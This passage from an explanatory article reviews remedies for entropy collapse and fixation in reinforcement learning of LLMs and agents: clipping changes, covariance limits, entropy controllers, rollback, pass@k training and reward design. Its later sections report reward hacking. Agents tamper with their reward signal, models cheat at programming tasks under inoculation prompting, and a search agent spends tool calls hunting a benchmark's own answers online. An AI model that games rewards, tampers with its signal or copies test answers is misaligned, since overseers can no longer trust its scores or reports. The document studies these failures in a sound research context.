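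*Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (Cao, Bai and colleagues, 2025) also reports that entropy exploded, but its 1.5-billion-parameter model still benefited from the bonus. With 8 to 32 attempts per problem, the model solved an average of 65.3% of problems across six benchmarks with the bonus and 61.6% without it. Plain GRPO was a weak baseline, since it reduced single-attempt accuracy from the starting model's 37.8% to 34.9%, while training with the bonus raised it to 40.8%.

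### Giving rare tokens more room

Raising the upper clipping limit is a simpler change. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, raised it from 0.2 to 0.28 and left the lower limit at 0.2. A token with a probability of 1% can then reach 1.28% in one batch instead of 1.2%, and a token at 0.1% needs at least 26 batches to reach 50% instead of 35.

The full DAPO system scored 50% on AIME 2024 with a 32-billion-parameter model, compared with 30% for ordinary GRPO. Only two of those 20 points came from the higher limit, which took the score from 36% to 38%. The largest single gain, from 42% to 50%, came from dynamic sampling, which discards questions for which a model's answers are all right or all wrong and keeps sampling until the batch is full. The researchers added the changes one after another, so each gain may depend on the order.

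Dynamic sampling should also help a model move away from an option it almost always chooses. If the model chooses that option 99.9% of the time, 98% of groups contain no alternative. Dynamic sampling replaces those groups, which requires generating roughly 1,000 answers for each useful comparison. It can't help with an option that the model never generates.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that the higher upper limit helped retain entropy during prolonged training. But the change doesn't set a target level for entropy. In Verma's search agent it only delayed the collapse, and Petrenko and colleagues found that entropy could instead rise uncontrollably.

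Chen and colleagues made the limits depend on the token's probability, with more room for rare tokens and less for common ones. Their most successful schedule widened the upper limit for rare tokens in the first half of training to raise entropy, then widened the lower limit in the second half to reduce it. With this schedule, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 33.1% on AIME 2024, compared with 24.4% for GRPO and 30.5% for a uniformly higher upper limit. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B gained only about one point over GRPO, scoring 17.0% instead of 15.9%. The schedule also needs tuning, since switching phases earlier or later than halfway gave worse results.

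### Restraining a few tokens

Cui and colleagues, who linked scores to entropy with a formula, also proposed two methods that leave nearly all of the update alone. Both methods score each sampled token by

(ln p − average ln p) × (A − average A)

where p is the token's probability, A is its advantage, and the averages are over the batch. Tokens with high scores contribute most to the covariance that lowers entropy. Clip-Cov removes a few of them from the update. KL-Cov keeps them but penalizes changes to their probabilities.

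Verma's search agent used Clip-Cov on two tokens in every 10,000, chosen from those that scored between 1 and 5. Verma describes these as tokens about which the model is already confident, but most of them probably are not. If the average entropy is 0.25 nats, the average ln p is −0.25, so even a token with a probability of 100% has an ln p only 0.25 above average. The largest possible advantage in a group of eight answers is about 2.65, when just one is right. The token's score is the product of these two numbers, so it is at most 0.66, below the minimum of 1.

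A token with a probability of 1% in a wrong answer with an advantage of −0.6 scores 2.6. At these settings, therefore, Clip-Cov mostly prevents training from suppressing rare tokens, which also helps keep entropy up. In Verma's run, entropy was closer to 0.7, so high-probability tokens could qualify, but only with an advantage above about 1.4.

Clip-Cov's results depend on the model. In Chen and colleagues' tests on AIME 2024, it scored 2.7 points higher than GRPO with the mathematics model and 2.0 points lower with the general one. Verma reports another run in which response length later collapsed despite Clip-Cov. In a run without Clip-Cov, entropy stayed high but accuracy fluctuated, and Verma concluded that "entropy alone is insufficient".

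Cao and colleagues penalize the model for leaving the reference policy only on tokens it is nearly certain about, and make the penalty four times as strong for those with high covariance. They also order the training problems, starting with those on which the model's answers agree most. Given several attempts, their 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 68.6% of problems, 3.3 percentage points more than with the entropy bonus.

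### Steering entropy towards a target

Petrenko and colleagues designed two methods that adjust themselves during training. The first, REPO, changes each token's advantage to

A − β(ln p + H)

where H is the entropy at that point in the answer. The bracket is negative for rare tokens, so their advantage rises. In the version they tested, β is a small number ζ (zeta) times the size of the advantage. Take a point where the entropy is 1 nat and a token with a probability of 1%. The bracket is −3.6, and at the maximum ζ of 0.05 the token gets 18% more reinforcement in a right answer and 18% less punishment in a wrong one.

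After each round, a controller doubles ζ if entropy is below its starting level and halves it if entropy is above that level. It can also reverse the sign to push entropy down. REPO needs only the probability of the token the model chose. An exact entropy bonus takes a lot of memory because it needs the probability of every token in the vocabulary at every position.

The second method, ADAPO, controls entropy by adjusting the upper clipping limit. The limit starts at 0.28, rises by 5% when entropy is too low, and falls by 5% when entropy is too high, within a range of 0.2 to 0.32.

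The tests used competition mathematics and AppWorld, where agents carry out tasks in simulated apps. GRPO lost nearly 90% of its entropy. REPO and ADAPO kept entropy steady and scored higher than GRPO and DAPO. But the best AppWorld scores, 79% on ordinary tasks and 71% on harder ones, came from a model trained without any entropy control. It used RLOO, which compares each answer with the average of the others, made a single update per batch, and stored numbers in the more precise 16-bit format. This approach is slower on large clusters because generating answers and updating the model can't happen at the same time.

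A stronger reason to preserve entropy is that it helps models learn later tasks. Petrenko and colleagues trained some models on mathematics and then on AppWorld, and others in the reverse order. In both orders, models first trained with GRPO did poorly at the second task, while those trained with DAPO or REPO continued to learn. Each curve averages three runs. This benefit matters less to a developer who trains a model on only one task than to one who plans several stages.

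Xu and colleagues' method, on-policy entropy flow optimization (OPEFO), estimates how much each token's update will raise or lower entropy. If U is the sum of the rises in a batch and D the sum of the falls, it sets

λ = (D − U) / (D + U)

and multiplies the updates that raise entropy by 1 + λ and those that lower it by 1 − λ. With D at 3 and U at 1, λ is 0.5, and both sums become 1.5. The estimated net change is then zero.

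Their comparison of seven methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B is useful because it puts most of these remedies side by side:

| Method | Average accuracy, six benchmarks | AIME 2024 problems solved in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.5% | 65.6% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 50.1% | 66.5% |
| Entropy bonus | 47.8% | 54.9% |
| Higher upper limit | 49.8% | 63.3% |
| Clip-Cov | 50.7% | 64.7% |
| KL-Cov | 50.5% | 65.5% |
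| OPEFO | 52.4% | 68.4% |

OPEFO did best on both measures, but 4.6 points of its 6.9-point lead over GRPO came from making one update per batch with a higher learning rate, which does not prevent entropy collapse. The higher limit, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov kept more entropy than GRPO but solved slightly fewer problems in 64 attempts. Those differences are too small to be meaningful because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points.

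The remaining gain of 2.3 points is hard to explain. The average λ during training was only 0.001, which means the falls in entropy exceeded the rises by about 0.2%. Fixing λ at that average gave 49.8%, slightly less than leaving the updates unchanged. The adjustment may matter only at certain moments, or chance may account for part of the gain. The researchers also picked each method's best checkpoint by its scores on these same benchmarks, which makes all the scores somewhat too high.

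Another drawback of holding entropy steady is that an agent has to lose entropy to converge. REPO, ADAPO and OPEFO do not check whether the entropy they preserve comes from useful alternatives or from mistakes. Chen and colleagues partly avoid this problem by lowering entropy in the second half of training.

### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

A more selective remedy intervenes only when entropy falls and reward has stopped improving. *Long-MDR* (Tai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter agent to research questions about images in up to 75 rounds of searches and other tool calls. The training software compares moving averages of entropy and answer scores. If entropy has dropped sharply while scores have stayed level for several checks in a row, the software restores a checkpoint from before the drop. Training then resumes with a larger entropy bonus and a 25% lower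 learning rate.

The researchers went back to step 20 and resumed training with a different bonus and learning rate. Entropy eventually recovered, and the resumed run scored higher on validation than the original continuation. Five steps later, it reached 42.3% on a browsing benchmark when allowed 75 rounds. The evidence is weak because it comes from one run and because the researchers changed both settings together. They also didn't resume a second run from step 20 with the old settings, so chance could explain some of the difference.

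Rollback discards training steps that take a long time to collect. From step 6 onward, collecting the 512 attempts for a single step took 25 minutes on average and up to 36. The trigger can also fire when nothing is wrong, since a policy that has found the best solution also shows falling entropy and flat reward. The only way to tell the difference is to resume training after the rollback and see whether the policy finds a better solution.

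### Rewarding different ways to succeed

Another group of methods gives up on entropy as a target and rewards useful variety directly. The most direct is to train for pass@k itself. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, a small increase in p raises its chance of solving it within k attempts at a rate of

k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹

When k is 8, this rate is 6.9 for a problem the model solves 2% of the time, 0.66 at 30%, and less than a millionth at 90%. Training therefore concentrates on difficult problems and stops sharpening answers to problems the model usually gets right.

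The objective also rewards hedging. Suppose a model cannot tell which of two methods a problem needs, and the first is right 60% of the time. Always using the first method gives it the best chance of succeeding in one attempt. To maximize its chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts, it should use the first method 60% of the time and the second 40%. It then solves 76% of problems in two attempts instead of 60%, but its success rate on the first attempt falls from 60% to 52%.

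Theory predicts that loss, but it does not always occur in practice. Zhipeng Chen and colleagues reported in 2025 that training for pass@k improved pass@k over ordinary training without harming single-attempt accuracy. A model that explores more may find better methods, which help on every attempt.

Diversity rewards are larger for successes that differ from the others. One such method, by Andre He and colleagues, gives more reward to correct answers that rank as less probable within their group. In theorem proving, it solved more problems than GRPO across a wide range of attempt counts.

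The earlier example of a common and a rare correct method shows how large such a reward must be. When the rare method appeared once in a group of 16 and earned the same reward as the common one, a single update reduced its share from 5% to 4.6%. With rewards of 1 for the rare method and 0.8 for the common one, the rare method's share still falls, to 4.8%. If the common method earns only 0.5, the rare method's share grows to 5.4%, but the model learns to answer correctly more slowly, with wrong answers falling from 40% to 24% instead of to 21%.

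These rewards also can't reinforce a rare method unless it turns up in the group, and often it doesn't. And if the measure of difference counts new wording as a new method, a model can earn the bonus by rephrasing the same solution, so the bonus would be another misspecified reward.

### Returning to promising states

When success requires a long series of unusual actions, these methods may not be enough. Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues introduced Go-Explore for such problems in 2019. It keeps an archive of states the agent has reached, returns to a promising one and explores from there, adding any new states it finds. A second phase trains a policy to follow the best routes reliably.

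An agent that can return to a state it has already reached doesn't have to repeat the lucky actions that got it there. The agent in the earlier example, which acted randomly 10% of the time, had almost no chance of taking ten particular actions in a row when each looked inferior. If it could save its place after each correct action, it would need about 40 tries per action, or 400 in total. On Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are very rare, Go-Explore averaged over 43,000 points, almost four times the previous best.

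The method needs a way to return to earlier states and a rule for which states to keep. Returning is easy in a simulator, or for a language model that is only writing, since its state is the text so far. It is harder for an agent that has sent an email or spent money. The archive of saved states can also grow without limit if the rule counts trivial differences as new states, such as each new picture on a television that changes channels at random.

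### Changing what the fixation earns

If the agent has already tried the better option, or the fixation earns at least as much, designers have to change the reward or the situation. One way is to reward each event only once. In the toy boat race, each arrow tile could give a reward once, and not again until the boat had crossed the other three. Stepping on and off one tile would then lose a point on every move after the first reward, while laps would earn as much as before.

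Metoyer's experiments indirectly support giving each reward only once, since agents whose needs never grew back earned nothing for a second pick-up and still learned DoorKey. But the agent then needs a memory or an input that shows which rewards it has already collected, because otherwise the same tile will seem to give rewards at random. The rule also fails for jobs that need repeating, such as watering plants. Potential-based shaping avoids the memory problem, but it cannot remove a loop that earns the main reward.

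Another remedy is to take the reward signal out of the agent's reach. Africa and Ting's models had no incentive to inflate their grades when an outside check set the reward. If the agent must have access to the signal, a penalty for tampering can help, as Metoyer's penalty for pressing the button did when it was large enough. For agents that plan, Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed judging every possible future by the agent's current reward function. A future in which the agent had rewritten that function to give the maximum reward for doing nothing would then score badly. This method works only if the agent has an explicit reward function and plans with it. An outside check also doesn't protect against output that fools the checker.

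When an agent follows a cue instead of the goal, designers can vary the training environments so that the cue doesn't always lead to the goal. Moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun levels was enough to greatly reduce the error. However, designers have to anticipate the cue, or at least have a generator that sometimes separates it from the reward. The exceptions also add up. If 20 cues each need to fail independently in 2% of levels, about a third of all levels will contain at least one exception. Researchers have mostly tested this method from the start of training, so there is less evidence that it would weaken an agent's existing attraction to a cue.

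### Limiting the spread of cheating

Inoculation prompting permits or even requests cheating during training. It doesn't stop the cheating, but it changes what else a model learns from cheating. In Anthropic's experiments on models that learned to cheat at programming, a one-line change to the prompt reduced misaligned behaviour elsewhere by 75–90%, although the models still cheated more than 99% of the time.

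The likely reason is that cheating against instructions fits a dishonest character, while a helpful model could cheat when it has permission. Inoculation does nothing about reward capture itself. The resulting model is good at cheating, and the developer has to rely on it not to cheat once the permission is removed. Inoculation is therefore best used as a backup, for flaws in the reward that developers haven't found.

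### Rewards with an ideal level

A homeostatic reward is meant to prevent fixation by making each additional unit of the same thing worth less. Suppose an agent's food and water are both three units too low, and it earns reward for reducing the sum of the squared gaps. The first unit of food earns 5 points, the second 3 and the third 1, while a fourth loses 1 point. After one unit of food, water is the better choice because its first unit still earns 5 points. If the agent instead earned 1 point for every unit of food, it would never have a reason to switch.

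Roland Pihlakas and Joel Pyykkö argued in 2024 that safety tests should include goals of this kind, where too much is a failure as well as too little. They reasoned that many human and biological goals have such limits, and that an agent with several of them cannot make up for neglecting one by overdoing another. Keramati and Gutkin showed that an agent that discounts later rewards maximizes this reward by keeping its internal variables close to their ideal levels over time. The incentive is therefore sound as long as the designers choose sensible levels and the agent can't tamper with the variables.

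Agents don't always learn to follow a sound incentive. Metoyer's agents with a tampering button failed to learn their task even though pressing the button could never earn more than solving the task. The agents that repeatedly picked up the key are an even clearer example, because they had no button and the squared drive should have led them to attend to other needs. When needs grew fastest, picking up the key again after four steps earned about 0.04 points, while moving a door would have earned nearly one point.

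A homeostatic reward can remove the incentive for excess but not the learning problems that produce a habit. In the same task, changing the optimizer by turning off the rescaling of advantages stopped the repeated pick-ups without any change to the reward.

### Did any remedy come from addiction research?

Homeostatic reward has the strongest connection to biology. It draws on theories of how animals regulate their bodies. Keramati and colleagues later applied the model to cocaine addiction, but it came from research on normal motivation, not from addiction treatment. The entropy bonus, clipping, covariance limits, rollback and pass@k training all came from optimization and statistics. In 2018 Behzadan and colleagues proposed research on diagnosing and treating harmful AI behaviour as psychological disorders, but they offered no tested treatment.

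Some remedies resemble ways of reducing compulsive behaviour in people. Taking away the tampering button is a little like cutting the dose of a Parkinson's drug that has caused gambling, and penalizing each press is like offering people incentives to abstain. Neither remedy required the theory of wanting. The theory would be useful here if it suggested a remedy that optimization theory would not, such as a way to reduce a cue's pull without changing its learned value. That would first require finding an agent in which pull and learned value are separate.

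Increasing the entropy bonus can't be the general answer, because raising β brings the probabilities of two actions closer together but never reverses their order. If an exploit earns more reward than the intended behavior, it remains more probable at every setting. In the text gridworlds, Çağatan and Zhao's entropy bonuses did not remove the exploits. Agents with the button were already acting almost at random, so they had little room for more entropy. Experience of the goal doesn't always help either, even when the goal earns more reward. Starting Metoyer's agents beside it did not stop them from picking up the key.

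Wider exploration can also uncover new exploits. Tai and colleagues reproduce in full one training attempt in which the agent had to count the life rings in a photograph of a hotel pool. The agent used at least eight of its 75 tool calls to look for the benchmark's own questions and answers on GitHub, Hugging Face and elsewhere. It found the right answer after searching for the hotel by name, but a correct answer copied from the benchmark would have earned the same score. The researchers blocked such pages during formal evaluation.
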